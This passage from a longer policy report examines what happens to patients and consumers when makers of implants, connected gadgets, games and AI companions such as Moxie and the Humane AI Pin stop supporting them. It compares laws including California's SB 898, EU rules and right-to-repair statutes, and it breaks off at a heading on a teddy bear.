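Users saw simple shapes in black and white. *Brain-computer interface commercialization* (Powell and Zhou, 2026) reports that one user could make out the form of a singer on stage and the stripes of a pedestrian crossing. This vision depended on equipment outside the eye. Barbara Campbell had used the implant for four years when she heard three beeps while changing trains in the New York subway. The system had powered down, and the patches of light and dark vanished, according to the American radio programme Science Friday.

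European regulators approved the Argus II in 2011. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) followed in 2013 under its Humanitarian Device Exemption, a route for rare conditions that requires evidence of safety and probable benefit but not the usual large trials. Second Sight hoped to reach 2,000 patients within five years, but nearly a decade later it had reached about 350 (about 400 according to Zhou and colleagues). Powell and Zhou report revenue of about $32 million, against almost $300 million in investment and grants over two decades. Medicare, the US public insurer, agreed to pay $150,000 for the device, but surgery and rehabilitation cost another $350,000, and surgeons often delayed further operations until they knew someone would pay.

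Second Sight began phasing out the implant in 2019 and, according to Upworthy Science, dismissed nearly 80% of its staff in March 2020. Ross Doerr, a user, learned of the company's troubles only when one of its vision therapists told him that her whole department was being laid off. Second Sight stopped technical support for existing users that year, although Fierce Biotech's *'Fantastic technology and a lousy company'*, which summarises an IEEE Spectrum investigation, mentions a remaining supply of some external parts and remote support for doctors. The company could no longer repair or replace the implants.

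The cause was the loss of the maker's support, not a cloud shutdown. The Argus II processed images on equipment the user carried, without a server. That kind of local control would keep a connected lamp working after a cloud shutdown, but Argus II users still needed someone to repair their equipment.

When Jeroen Perk's video processing unit broke, he searched online forums for another user with spare parts, according to *Hundreds of visually impaired patients left stranded by obsolete vision software* in Becker's Hospital Review. Doerr could not have an MRI scan because the scanner might interact dangerously with his implant. He has since mostly stopped using it, partly for fear of wearing it out and partly because he dislikes the company. Another user said he was fine "as long as nothing goes wrong", according to BioEdge, a bioethics news site.

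Some people had stopped using the Argus II for other reasons. Zhou and colleagues cite a long-term study in which all ten patients had given it up, after 3.3 years on average, mainly because it worked poorly, gave low-quality vision and took a lot of concentration. The study was small, but it means that fewer people lost vision they relied on than had received implants. Anyone with the implant may still need a surgeon who understands it, even if they never switch it on, because known problems include scarring and detachment of the retina. *Leber congenital amaurosis/early-onset severe retinal dystrophy* (Daich Varela, Cabral de Guimaraes and colleagues, 2021) reports that 12 of the 30 patients in one trial had serious complications.

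### Who holds the Argus technology now

In 2022 Second Sight merged with Nano Precision Medical, a company developing implants that release drugs. The combined company took the name Vivani Medical and put the eye technology into a subsidiary, Cortigent. MedTech Dive reported that Cortigent had seven employees and had acknowledged that the earlier layoffs made it harder to support existing users.

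Cortigent's main project is Orion, an implant that directly stimulates the brain's visual area. Six people have received one. In July 2026, Vivani Medical's *Vivani Announces Entry into Merger Agreement* (2026) set out a plan to merge Cortigent into a subsidiary of ClearOne, a Nasdaq-listed company that has sold its conferencing equipment business. ClearOne ended 2025 with $220,000 in unrestricted cash, according to Koff's *Orion Cortical Implant Finds Yet Another Home* (2026), and both companies have disclosed substantial doubt in their accounts about whether they can stay in business.

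Koff expects the planned raise of $10 million to $15 million to pay for early work on Orion and preparation for a trial of about 60 patients, but probably not for the trial itself. secwatch.observer's *ClearOne gets Nasdaq delisting notice after missing $2.5M stockholders' equity rule* (2026) reported that Nasdaq's staff decided on 8 October 2026 to remove ClearOne from the exchange because it had too little equity. ClearOne said it would ask for a hearing, which would postpone the removal. Argus users have a company to contact, but its survival depends on investors who want a different product.

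### Headache and spinal stimulators

Autonomic Technologies, of San Francisco, made a stimulator for cluster headaches, which are rare and extremely painful. Surgeons implanted it in the cheek, and patients held a remote control against the skin to power it during an attack. The company had collapsed by the end of 2019, leaving more than 700 users without support. Patients and doctors lost access to the software that adjusted the stimulation, and the remote's battery was not designed for users to replace.

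Two patients used their professional training to cope. Markus Möllmann-Bohle, an electrical engineer, repaired the remote's charging port and replaced its battery several times. When his American supplier stopped making the unusual battery, he had a Chinese company make one to order. His health insurer first told him not to tamper with the device, but later paid for the parts. Timothy White, who had trained as a doctor, found a migraine drug that suppressed his headaches at three times the recommended dose, but he worries about its long-term effects.

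Another company, now called Realeve, announced in late 2020 that it had acquired the patents. It told users that it couldn't support them until regulators approved its version of the device. By December 2022 it had permission to distribute replacement remotes and software in Denmark, but Möllmann-Bohle, in Germany, was still waiting. In Humphries' terms, Realeve had the knowledge, in the form of the designs, but for two years it lacked the legal authority to help willing customers.

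Nuvectra, a Texas company whose spinal cord stimulators treated chronic pain, was in Chapter 11 bankruptcy by November 2019, according to Neurotech Reports, an industry newsletter. At least 3,000 people had its implants. They were better off than the headache patients in one respect, because several larger companies made similar stimulators. Switching to one required an otherwise unnecessary operation and weeks of recovery, and cost about $40,000. Anjum Bux, a pain specialist in Kentucky with about 70 Nuvectra patients, told Drew that in his experience insurers paid. Switching all 3,000 patients would have cost about $120 million.

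### Treatments and tests that depend on an app

Pear Therapeutics more closely resembled the connected products in earlier sections. It sold phone apps that doctors prescribed, including reSET for addiction and Somryst for chronic insomnia. Patients unlocked a course of treatment with a code, and doctors followed their progress on an online dashboard. Both steps needed working servers. Pear filed for bankruptcy in April 2023, and within weeks other companies had agreed to buy the apps. Without a buyer, new patients could not have started a course.

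Cue Health sold a small reader for home tests, mainly for COVID-19, that sent each result to a phone app. In May 2024 the FDA told people to stop using the COVID-19 tests because Cue had made unauthorised changes that could cause false results. The company laid off its staff and filed for bankruptcy later that month. The reader needed both the app and disposable cartridges that only Cue made, so keeping the app running would have helped owners only until their cartridges ran out or expired.

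Pear and Cue customers could turn to an ordinary therapist or a different test. Users of the implants that needed no server had fewer options, so a product's dependence on the cloud is a poor guide to how much harm its maker's failure will do.

### Leaving an implant in, removing it or finding other support

Doctors usually leave an unsupported implant where it is. Removal is often too risky, expensive or unnecessary, and a device that still works may keep working for years. But an implant that no longer works can get in the way of a later one, and it can make an MRI scan dangerous because the scanner's radio waves can heat metal wires in the body. Radiologists normally rely on the maker's instructions to know which scans are safe. A CT scan uses X-rays, which avoids the heating but shows some soft tissue less clearly.

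Taking out only part of a device may not solve this. *Definition of Implanted Neurological Device Abandonment* (Okun, Marjenin and colleagues, April 2024), a statement by doctors, engineers, ethicists and patients, also covers research on heart pacemakers, where the recorded problems included infections, broken fragments of wire, and heating of partly abandoned devices during MRI.

Full removal is also risky, especially in the eye. Ramirez and colleagues describe an experimental retinal implant, the EPI-RET3, that surgeons implanted in six people and removed after 28 days. The removal tore one patient's retina, which needed laser treatment and silicone oil, and two patients lost a little of their remaining light perception. An Argus II implanted for ten years could be harder to remove, because scar tissue can form around the electrodes.

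Some patients also experience removal as a loss. NeuroVista, which was developing a brain implant, became insolvent in 2013. One participant in its trial later said, "They took away that part of me." Okun and colleagues think the distress may be greatest for patients whose device worked best. They do not settle who should pay for removal, and they recommend deciding each case separately, considering whether a future software update might make a dead implant useful again.

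Outside support has worked best when it came from people who already knew the device. The Freehand system, which restores hand and arm movement to paralysed people, lost its manufacturer in 2001, when about 350 people were using it. Its inventor, Hunter Peckham, and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University in Ohio have kept repairing the systems using old stock and research grants. The university also supports Jennifer French, whose leg implant lets her stand. Her system has failed four times, and the team has provided the surgery and parts each time, but French knows that their help depends on the next grant.

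An AI coding agent could perhaps recover a lost programming protocol, as Codex did for Apple's routers. But anyone trying this with a stimulator would need spare implants to experiment on, and a regulator's approval before using the result on a patient.

Leaving a working implant in place is normally sensible. While the maker still has staff, the patient's clinic should try to get a spare external unit, a copy of the implant's settings and written instructions for MRI scans. If the implant has stopped working and a good replacement exists, as it did for Nuvectra's patients, surgery to replace it may be worth the risk. Without a replacement, the reasons to remove the implant are a medical problem, such as an infection, or the need for a scan that the implant makes unsafe.

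### Money set aside in advance

Anders Sandberg, a philosopher at Oxford quoted by BioEdge, points out that a moral duty to support implants is useless once the company is bankrupt and can't carry it out. He concludes that patients should be told the maker could fail before they consent to surgery. That would be fairer to them, but someone with untreatable pain may consent despite almost any warning, and would still need a source of replacement batteries if the maker failed.

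Drew lists several ways to have money ready if a device maker fails: an escrow account, an insurance policy, a partner charity, a fund with government backing, or priority for patients in bankruptcy. Priority is the weakest, because it gives patients a better claim on a company that may have nothing left. An escrow account or insurance policy exists before the company fails and can pay someone other than the maker.

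If a regulator had required Second Sight to set aside $30,000 for each implant, a fifth of the price Medicare agreed to pay, the fund would have held $10.5 million after 350 implants. Cortigent, which has a handful of employees, lost $2.2 million in 2024, so by a rough estimate the fund could have kept a company of that size going for nearly five years. A team that only repaired old devices might have made the money last longer, but the fund would probably still have run out before the youngest users died.

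Robert Levy, a neurosurgeon in Florida, chaired Nuvectra's medical advisory board but left about five months before the bankruptcy because he thought the company was neglecting its patients. He now refuses to implant a new company's device unless the company sends him a letter guaranteeing support if the business fails. A surgeon could also ask for proof that an insurer or a fund backs the guarantee.

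### Technical files and shared parts

If an independent body had held Autonomic Technologies' programming software, doctors could have kept adjusting the stimulators after 2019. Peckham goes further and plans to publish the designs of his team's new implants so that anyone can build on them. Regulators would need to decide in advance who may use the files and under what conditions. Realeve's experience suggests that patients could otherwise wait years, even with the files available.

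Design files would have helped Argus users less. Second Sight designed its own electrode array and chip, and contract manufacturers charged a lot to make them in small numbers. Even a complete set of drawings wouldn't make it affordable to restart production for 350 people. The external unit would be more practical to reproduce, because a replacement could use ordinary electronics and wouldn't require eye surgery.

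Shared standards for parts would help most where several companies make similar implants. Pacemaker makers agreed in the early 1990s to standardise the connection between the power supply and the rest of the device, so that parts from different companies would work together. In a 2021 survey of surgeons who implant nerve stimulators, 86% supported standard connectors. With standard connectors, some Nuvectra patients might have kept the wires along their spines and had only the pulse generator replaced, which is a smaller operation. A first-of-its-kind device has no competitors whose parts could replace its own, but a standard battery would still have spared Möllmann-Bohle much of his search.

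### Duties after a clinical trial

People in trials often receive an implant before anyone knows whether the company will ever sell it. Okun and colleagues count it as abandonment if the organisers did not tell participants during consent how they would get access to the device and its care after the trial, and then made no reasonable effort to provide them. A failed trial alone does not count. Outside trials, their definition covers failing to give patients reasonable medical, technical or financial support before the end of the device's labelled lifetime, failing to tell them who will be responsible for that support, and failing to deal with immediate needs such as an infection or reprogramming.

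The labelled lifetime gives companies and insurers a number to plan with, which "lifelong care" does not, but it also lets the duty end while the patient still depends on the implant. The definition has no legal force, so its use depends on regulators, hospitals and ethics committees writing it into their own rules.

Developers disagree about what participants deserve after a trial ends. In the interview study *Developer perspectives on the ethics of AI-driven neural implants*, one developer described the shock of a paralysed participant who had trained for a long time to control an exoskeleton, a wearable robotic frame, and had to give it up when the trial ended. Another had written continued access into a trial's plan, citing the Declaration of Helsinki, the medical profession's main statement on research ethics. A third called continued access a grey area, because researchers tell participants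 many times that they may not benefit personally.

Repeated warnings are a fair answer to a participant whose implant never worked, but they are less convincing when the device worked and its removal or neglect leaves the participant worse off than during the trial. The Autonomic Technologies case is harder still because Möllmann-Bohle was in a study of a product already approved for sale in Europe. He was four years into a five-year commitment when the company running the study phoned to say it was over.

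### Notice in Europe and the United States

Since 10 January 2025, Article 10a of the EU's Medical Device Regulation has required a manufacturer to give warning if it expects to interrupt or stop supplying a device and can reasonably foresee serious harm to patients as a result. The manufacturer must normally give at least six months' notice to the national authority and to the distributors, hospitals and health professionals it supplies directly. Distributors must pass the warning on.

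Six months' notice could give a clinic time to stock external processors or find another treatment. But the article concerns the supply of devices, so it doesn't oblige the company to continue repairs, training or advice for people who already have one. It also doesn't require the company to notify patients directly, and it allows shorter notice in exceptional circumstances, which a company that suddenly runs out of money would probably claim. The EU's support-period rules for connected consumer products exclude medical devices, so they don't fill this gap.

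American law requires less. Makers of certain critical devices must warn the FDA about a permanent halt or serious interruption in manufacturing, but only during or in advance of a public health emergency. The FDA cannot order a company to keep making a device, and no general federal rule requires an implant maker to fund continued support in case the company fails. American patients therefore rely mainly on the company's promises, the surgeon's caution and the insurer's willingness to pay for a replacement.

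### The cost to small companies

Small companies develop many of the most original implants, and a duty to fund support for decades could stop some of them from starting. Second Sight, which made the Argus II, never turned a profit, even though it chose a regulatory route that saved it millions of dollars. Its gross margin in 2018 was 29%, so a $150,000 device left roughly $43,500 after the cost of making it. A $30,000 contribution toward long-term support would have taken more than two thirds of that. Investors might then have refused to fund the company, and nobody would have received the implant. Patients with rare diseases would lose most from such a rule, because large companies have the least reason to serve them.

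However, the company could pass this cost on to insurers, who have a reason to pay it because they also pay for replacements when a maker fails. Surgery, rehabilitation and the device together cost about $500,000 per Argus patient, so $30,000 would have added 6%. A pooled fund would be cheaper for each company than a separate account, because most contributors would not fail at the same time. Charging per implant would also keep contributions small for companies with few patients.

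Small companies also lose business by doing nothing, because surgeons like Levy already turn away new makers that can't guarantee support. Ronald Triolo, who designed French's implant, thinks a safety net could become a selling point. But Peter Donato, Realeve's interim chief executive in 2022, doubted that companies would pay for one "unless, and until, the governments force it on us".

Donato is probably right, since a company that is alone in paying for a safety net has higher costs than its rivals. A rule that applied to every maker would remove this disadvantage. It could start with approved implants, with a charge on each one to fund the safety net. The requirements could be lighter for early trials, where a university or new company may only be able to afford a written plan for care after the trial and a stock of spare parts.

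## Writing rules on how long support lasts and how it ends

The argument for a rule that binds every maker applies to ordinary connected products as well as implants. Lawmakers can require companies to disclose a support period they choose themselves, or set a minimum. They also have to decide when the period starts, how much notice owners get, what the product must still do after support ends, and who enforces the rule.

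In 2026, California's legislature debated most of these choices in SB 898, a bill that passed the state Senate but not the Assembly.

### California's SB 898

The bill, by Senator Akilah Weber Pierson, covered physical consumer products that need an internet connection for at least some of their functions. The Senate passed it by 30 votes to 8 on 27 May 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB898* (2026). In that version, a maker had to support each product for at least five years from the month it first went on sale, and could not shorten a support period it had announced. It had to print the period on the packaging and publish it online. Six months before support ended, and again on the last day, it had to notify owners, list the functions they would lose and explain how to keep using the product safely.

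The bill defined support as everything the product needed to function. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection noted in June that a maker would break the law if, during the promised period, it dropped an app or cloud service that the product needed for ordinary use. A rule that covers only security updates, by contrast, lets a company close its servers and still comply.

A five-year minimum would have helped some of the owners described in earlier sections. Amazon ended cloud support for the Halo Rise less than a year after launching it, and Spotify disabled Car Thing less than three years after its public launch. But the early Nest thermostats, the SoundTouch speakers and the old Kindles had support for much longer than five years. Their owners would have gained more from the notice rule, especially Kindle owners, who got about six weeks' warning.

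In June, Weber Pierson agreed to drop the five-year minimum. The new text required a support period "consistent with the reasonable expectations of a consumer", judged by the nature of the product, its price, its advertising and the support periods of comparable products. It also let a maker shorten the period because of unforeseeable circumstances beyond its control, such as bankruptcy, the loss of another company's service that it could not reasonably replace, or a security flaw it could not reasonably fix. Both changes answered objections from the Civil Justice Association of California, a business group concerned with lawsuits.

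The new test was weaker for most buyers. If every maker of smart plugs offers two years, two years becomes the period for comparable products. An owner who thinks a company has promised too little would also have to persuade a court, whereas anyone can check whether a promise is shorter than five years. But for a refrigerator, the test might have required more than five years. A minimum for each category of product would have allowed for such differences and still given makers and buyers a definite number of years.

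Two Assembly committees approved the amended bill, by 11 votes to 4 and 8 to 3. On 13 August the Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills will cost the state, held it in committee. CalMatters' *SB 898* (2026) lists the decision without a reason. The Senate Appropriations Committee had earlier said the cost was unknown, but warned that cases brought by the attorney general could put significant pressure on the courts. According to RCRC's *Senate and Assembly Appropriations Committees Act on Nearly 700 Bills* (2026), bills that survived the August hearings had to pass the full house by the end of the month. The two-year session ended then too, so supporters now need a new bill.

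### The arguments over the bill

Consumer Reports, which wrote the model law behind SB 898, argued that buyers would choose better-supported products if they could see the dates. It also argued that notifying owners would reduce the number of "zombie" devices, which stay online without security updates and which attackers can use to take down websites or enter home networks.

The first argument is strong, since FTC staff found no support period on 89% of the product pages they checked. The second assumes that people who receive a notice will act on it. Some will keep using an old router anyway. But in Consumer Reports' survey, four in ten people whose device had lost support found out only when it stopped working, and a notice would at least give them the choice.

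The consumer group CALPIRG added that the bill would prevent electronic waste. It cited Microsoft's decision to end support for Windows 10, which it said had turned 400 million computers into waste. This is a poor example because Microsoft had supported Windows 10 for ten years, twice the bill's minimum, and people can keep using a computer after its updates stop.

The main opponents were two business groups. The Consumer Technology Association, which represents more than 1,200 companies, argued in *CTA Opposition to Senate Bill 898, Connected Consumer Products* (2026) that different rules in each state would raise costs. It preferred the US Cyber Trust Mark, a voluntary federal label. To earn the label, a manufacturer must have its product tested and state how long it will support the product, which shoppers can look up by scanning a code.

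A federal standard would be simpler than 50 state laws. But a maker that expects to stop supporting a product early can leave off a voluntary label, and the makers in the FTC study were already free to publish an end date for support.

The association also objected that six months' notice was unrealistic because a maker may not know that far ahead when support will end. That is true of a maker that hasn't promised a support period, but one that has published an end date knows it years ahead. The June amendments also allowed for emergencies.

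The California Chamber of Commerce's *SB 898 (Weber Pierson) Connected Consumer Products* (2026), a letter written with General Motors and three technology and games associations, criticised fixed end dates more generally. A car's connected features may depend on a mobile network that another company switches off. A cautious maker might promise less support than it expects to provide, and a maker whose product sells badly would have to keep paying for its servers. The Chamber suggested letting companies promise updates for "as long as reasonably feasible".

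With that wording, a buyer would know no more than before. Someone who buys a product that turns out to be unpopular has still paid full price. Makers would probably promise too little at first, which is an argument for a legal minimum. They can extend a promise later, as Apple, Amazon and Signify have done.

Some of the Chamber's other objections led to changes or deserved to:

- **Contacting owners.** The Chamber warned that companies would have to collect and keep customers' contact details, although California's privacy laws encourage them to keep less. After the June amendments, a maker had to email only owners whose addresses it knew, and to post the notice online and, if practicable, in the app.
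- **Free replacements.** The Chamber called it disproportionate to make companies replace products at the end of support. But the bill required this only of businesses that leased out a product or provided it as part of a service, such as an internet provider renting out a router.
- **Existing stock.** A product made before the law might still be in a shop on 1 January 2027, when the law would have taken effect. The maker could not have planned for the new duties. The amendments did not fix this, although a later starting date would have.

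The Chamber also feared lawsuits. A violation would have counted as a deceptive practice under California's Unfair Competition Law, which Portal's buyers are using against Meta. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, public prosecutors can also seek up to $2,500 for each violation. If a court counted each owner who received no notice as a separate violation, a company that failed to notify 1,000 owners could owe $2.5 million. The court has to consider how serious the misconduct was and what the company can afford, so an honest mistake should cost much less.

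The committee also considered whether making companies publish a support period would violate their freedom of speech. It concluded that the requirement was reasonable, because American courts generally allow states to require factual statements that prevent consumers from being confused or deceived.

### Other states, Britain and the European Union

A Massachusetts committee reported a similar bill, S.3190, on 22 July 2026. The Massachusetts Senate's *An Act relative to consumer connected devices* (2026) would make companies disclose how long they will support a device, forbid them to shorten that period after a sale, and require six months' notice. It sets no minimum support period. It would also protect owners who run small businesses. Unlike the California bill, it would let buyers sue for damages, including lost wages and the cost of a substitute.

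New York's S.8507 would also require disclosure. It was in a Senate committee in January 2026, according to LegiList's *Enacts the "connected consumer product end of life disclosure act"* (2025).

Since April 2024, Britain's Product Security and Telecommunications Infrastructure Act has required makers to publish the minimum period for which they will supply security updates, in terms that someone without technical knowledge can understand. The Act sets no minimum length for that period, but the regulator can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

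The British law seems to have made support periods easier to find, since Which? found them much more often in Britain than FTC staff did in America later that year. The comparison is rough because Which? checked brands and the FTC staff checked individual products.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a 2024 regulation on the security of hardware and software, goes further. Makers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026. From 11 December 2027, they will have to fix vulnerabilities in new products for a support period based on how long people can expect to use the product. The period must be at least five years, unless the product's expected life is shorter. Before the sale, the maker must tell buyers the month and year support ends.

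| Rule | Minimum period | Start of the period | Does it keep servers running? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 898, as the Senate passed it | 5 years | First sale of the model | Yes |
| SB 898, as amended in June | What a consumer can reasonably expect | First sale of the model | Yes |
| Massachusetts S.3190 | None | Purchase, or the maker can give an end date | Unclear |
| UK product security law | None | The maker gives an end date | No |
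| EU Cyber Resilience Act | 5 years, or the expected life if shorter | When the maker puts the product on the market | No |

The Massachusetts bill is unclear about whether the maker must keep servers running. It counts "necessary cloud infrastructure" as part of the product, but lists only technical support, security updates and bug fixes as the maker's duties. A maker could argue that closing a server breaches none of these duties.

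The Cyber Resilience Act has a similar gap. It treats a maker's remote data processing as part of a product if one of the product's functions would not work without that processing, so the maker has to keep a lamp's cloud server secure. But the maker can also remove the server's security holes by shutting it down. Vorwerk gave rising security standards as its reason for closing Neato's cloud, and other companies may do the same once the Act applies in full.

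The start date of the support period matters most to late buyers. Under the Senate's version of SB 898, someone who bought a product four years after launch was sure of only one year of support. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, still preferred a fixed end date for each model, because nobody would have to track when each unit was sold. A law could set a fixed date and still protect late buyers by requiring the date to fall a certain time after the last sale. The definitions in the Massachusetts bill include a gap of at least one year. With a three-year gap, Belkin's small Wemo plug, last sold in November 2023, would have kept its cloud service until November 2026, about ten months longer than it did.

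### What right-to-repair laws add

Right-to-repair laws give owners access to the parts, tools, information and software they need to fix a product. California's law, in force since July 2024, requires makers of electronics and appliances with a wholesale price of $100 or more to supply these for at least seven years after they last made the model. For products priced from $50 to $99.99, the period is three years. New York, Minnesota, Oregon and several other states have similar laws.

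The EU's Directive 2024/1799 has applied since 31 July 2026. It requires makers of certain products, including washing machines, refrigerators, phones and tablets, to repair them on request, free or for a reasonable price, even when the shop is no longer liable. Makers may not use contract terms, hardware or software to obstruct a repair without a legitimate reason. If a consumer chooses a repair while the shop is still liable, the shop's liability lasts another 12 months. The directive's list does not include smart plugs, thermostats or speakers.

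Even if these laws covered every connected product, they would not replace a closed server. When Belkin shut down the Wemo cloud, the plugs' switches, radios and power supplies still worked. A plug fitted with a new circuit board would still have tried to reach the closed server. Owners lacked the server's software and a way to make the plugs accept commands from another server.

An owner in California could try to argue that the server's software is a repair tool, since the state's repair law defines tools to include software needed to return a product to full function. But the law also protects trade secrets, and it doesn't require anyone to run a cloud service or give one away. Repair rights are more useful after a control transfer, when an owner can operate a device without its maker and may need a new battery.

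### The Stop Killing Games campaign

Requiring companies to leave products usable after closing their servers would address the problem directly. Stop Killing Games, a campaign by video game players, has asked for such a requirement. In *Stop Killing Videogames*, Rodriguez-Amat (2026) traces the campaign to April 2024, when the French publisher Ubisoft withdrew its racing game The Crew and blocked everyone who had bought it from playing.

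The campaign's European petition asked for a law requiring publishers to leave games playable when they end support. Publishers would keep their copyright and would not have to run servers forever. They could instead release an offline version or let players run their own servers. The petition collected more than 1.29 million valid signatures and met the signature threshold in 24 EU countries, according to the European Commission (2026).

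On 16 June 2026 the European Commission declined to propose such a law, calling the duty disproportionate in its *Communication from the Commission on the European Citizens’ Initiative* (2026). A game may contain music, car brands or software that the publisher has licensed for a limited time, and its server programs may include trade secrets. Converting a game would take engineering and testing, and players could be at risk on servers that nobody polices. The Commission also argued that existing law lets consumers recover money if a game closes sooner than they could reasonably expect.

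Expiring licences are a real obstacle for games already on sale, but the organisers had told the Commission that they wanted the duty to apply only to games not yet developed. Publishers of those games could negotiate longer licences and plan an offline version from the start. The Commission did not estimate what that would cost.

Consumer groups also pointed out that some single-player games contact a server only to check the player's account. Removing that check should be cheap and reveal few secrets. The Commission reported this point but did not consider a duty limited to such games.

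The right to a refund is less certain when a contract has no fixed length. A player who pays in advance for five years can recover a fifth of the price if the publisher closes the game after four. But many contracts are open-ended, so a court would have to decide how long the player could reasonably have expected the game to last. The EU's highest court has not yet ruled on this question. The consumer groups also told the Commission that players mainly want to keep their games rather than get their money back.

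The European Commission said it could not propose the duty "at this stage", which leaves it some room to change its mind (*Commission will engage with industry following European Citizens' Initiative*, 2026). It plans to begin talks by the end of 2026 on a voluntary code of conduct for publishers. The campaign's founder insisted that change was still coming (Bailey, *EU rules against Stop Killing Games*, 2026). The British government has also refused to change its consumer law on disabled games.

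California considered a more flexible rule. The Assembly's *AB 1921 (Ward)* (2026) would have required a publisher to give 60 days' notice and then either make continued play possible or refund buyers. A publisher that could not renew a licence could have paid refunds instead. The bill would also have banned publishers from selling games they no longer supported.

The bill passed the Assembly but failed in a Senate committee on 29 June. The committee agreed to reconsider it (LegiScan, *CA AB1921*, 2026), but *California bill to preserve online games fails committee vote* (Holt, 2026) described the campaign as blocked for that session.

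A duty to leave products usable would be easier to justify for many household devices than for online games. A smart plug contains no licensed music and needs no other players. Bose showed with its SoundTouch speakers that a company can add local control to products launched more than a decade earlier. Security is a bigger concern, although an owner with local control can reduce the risk by blocking the device's internet access. The duty would be much harder to meet for a product that relies on remote computing, such as a smart speaker.

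### Rules for an insolvent maker

Most of these rules would have done little for Insteon's customers. The Senate's version of SB 898 made no exception for bankruptcy, but a customer who won a claim would still have had to collect from an insolvent company. The amended version let an insolvent maker end support early if it notified owners as soon as practicable. That could have given Insteon's customers up to 23 days' warning, the time between the transfer of the company's assets and the shutdown.

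The Massachusetts bill offers damages, but an insolvent maker may have no money to pay them. Under the British law, customers would have had a published date for the end of support, but no one to provide support until then. Repair laws might have left them with some spare parts.

The Cyber Resilience Act deals most directly with a maker that is about to close and can no longer meet its duties. The maker must warn the authorities and, as far as possible, its users before it closes. The managers of a failing company may ignore this rule, since the company couldn't pay a fine anyway. If they obey, device owners at least have time to save their settings and can avoid buying more of the product.

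To protect owners fully, a rule has to make the company act before it runs out of money. Lawmakers could require each product to pass a test with the internet disconnected before it goes on sale. If a product failed, its maker could instead put enough money in escrow to run the servers for a fixed period, as Consumer Reports has suggested. Making a plug or a thermostat that passes the test costs little. Escrow ties up money that a new company may not have and would raise prices, but if the company became insolvent, its customers would not have to compete with its creditors for that money.

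By the time it shut down, Insteon could not afford either option in AB 1921, continued use or a refund. That choice would have worked only if the company had prepared an offline version in advance.

### Services sold without hardware

SB 898, the Massachusetts bill and the British law apply only to physical products, so none of them covers a subscription to a hosted AI model. SB 898 would have covered a speaker or toy that used a hosted model for a function its maker had advertised. If the AI company withdrew the model, the maker would have had to find another one or prove that it could not reasonably do so. The June amendments mention the loss of another company's API as a possible excuse. Because several AI companies sell similar models, that excuse would often be hard to prove.

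The Cyber Resilience Act covers software as well as hardware, so it may apply to a chatbot's downloadable app and the servers behind it. It would require the provider to fix security holes, but not to keep a particular model available. The Act generally doesn't cover a model that customers use only through a website or an API.

EU consumer law applies to hosted AI services that consumers pay for, but the European Commission confirmed in its answer on games that the law sets no minimum duration for any digital service. A provider that ends a service sooner than consumers could reasonably expect may be in breach of contract. No court has decided how long consumers can reasonably expect an AI model to remain available. The Commission planned to publish a review of the directive by the end of 2026, which would cover how it applies to discontinued services.

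Much of SB 898 could apply to hosted models with little change. A provider could state how long it will offer a named model, keep to it, and warn customers six months before the end. This would reveal no trade secrets, but the provider would have to reserve computers for a model that few people might still use.

A duty to leave the model usable would require far more of the provider, which would have to publish the parameters or give them to another host. The Commission's worry about trade secrets applies more strongly here than to most games, because a retired model's parameters may reveal a lot about its successor. Published parameters also can't be recalled if people misuse them. A licensed host could keep them private, but it would need powerful computers and enough paying customers to cover the cost.

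## Ending AI companions, robots and gadgets

Some products rely on a hosted AI model for their main function, so they can do almost nothing once the model is no longer available. A Wemo plug that loses its cloud service can still turn on a lamp when someone presses its button, but a robot built for conversation has no comparable fallback. A child who talked to the robot every day may feel that a friend has died.

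### Moxie and OpenMoxie

The American company Embodied designed Moxie, a blue robot about a foot tall, to help children practise taking turns, making eye contact and handling their emotions. *I don't Want You to Die* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2025) reports that Moxie reached tens of thousands of American families. Embodied paid for the cloud language model that generated the robot's conversation, as Popular Science's *'I love you… goodbye'* explains.

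Embodied announced in December 2024 that it was closing. Axios' *Maker of AI robots for kids abruptly shutters* (2024) noted that parents were losing several hundred dollars each. According to Embodied's *Closing FAQs*, a lead investor had withdrawn from a funding round at the last minute. The robots would probably stop working "within days", but the company could not name a date, so parents could not plan a last conversation. The company offered no refunds. If it or its assets were sold, it would try to prioritize customers who had bought a robot in the previous 30 days. Families paying in instalments had to contact their lender.

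Embodied also told owners that nobody could replicate Moxie's cloud services locally. Within about two months it had released software that did much of what those services had done. Embodied's *OpenMoxie Release* describes a server program that a family runs at home in place of the company's cloud. The robot first needed a final update, and Embodied planned to close its servers by 30 January 2025. Robots that stayed switched off until the servers closed presumably missed the update. Embodied had no support staff left, so it referred owners to a Reddit forum and a TikTok video. Families using OpenMoxie still need to find a language model to supply the conversation.

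Yang and colleagues call OpenMoxie damage control because it came late and was hard to install. That is a little harsh, since Insteon's customers got nothing from the company when it ran out of money. But families did have to do the technical work while already dealing with an upset child. *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) summarises a case study by Cagiltay and colleagues, which found that the shutdown burdened families both emotionally and technically.

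Yang and colleagues showed 72 American adults a four-minute video of distressed children losing their robots, to find out whom the public holds responsible. The participants most often named the company, but many also named parents, developers, marketers or the government. They split almost evenly on whether the service should have to continue, even though the researchers had picked four upsetting clips from the 11 they found, which probably made people more sympathetic.

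### The Humane AI Pin

Embodied had no money for refunds, but Humane, maker of the AI Pin, had a buyer. The pin was a small computer worn on the chest that made calls and answered spoken questions. Humane sold it for $699 from April 2024 and later for $499, plus $24 a month, according to SlashGear's *Humane Is Killing Its Disastrous AI Pin*. Reviewers hated it. Fortune (2025) reported on 19 February that Humane was closing the pin business as part of a sale to HP, and that the pins would stop working normally nine days later.

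After the shutdown, Humane's pins could no longer make calls, send messages, answer questions with AI or use cloud storage. Android Authority reported that Humane would delete all customer data that same day, so owners had to download their photos and notes before then. According to TechSpot, the pins could still show their battery level.

Digital Trends reported that Humane refunded only pins shipped on or after 15 November 2024 and that owners had to claim by 27 February. Subscribers also got back the unused part of their monthly fee. Someone who bought a pin at launch had paid about $940 for ten months of use and got no refund for the device.

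Humane could probably have refunded more buyers. Amazon's 12-month refund rule for Halo trackers would have covered every pin ever sold. Wareable puts the sale to HP at $116 million and cites reports that about 10,000 pins had sold by August 2024. Refunding that many at the launch price would have cost $7 million, or 6% of the sale price, though Humane may have owed much of the rest to creditors and investors.

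### FoloToy's teddy bear

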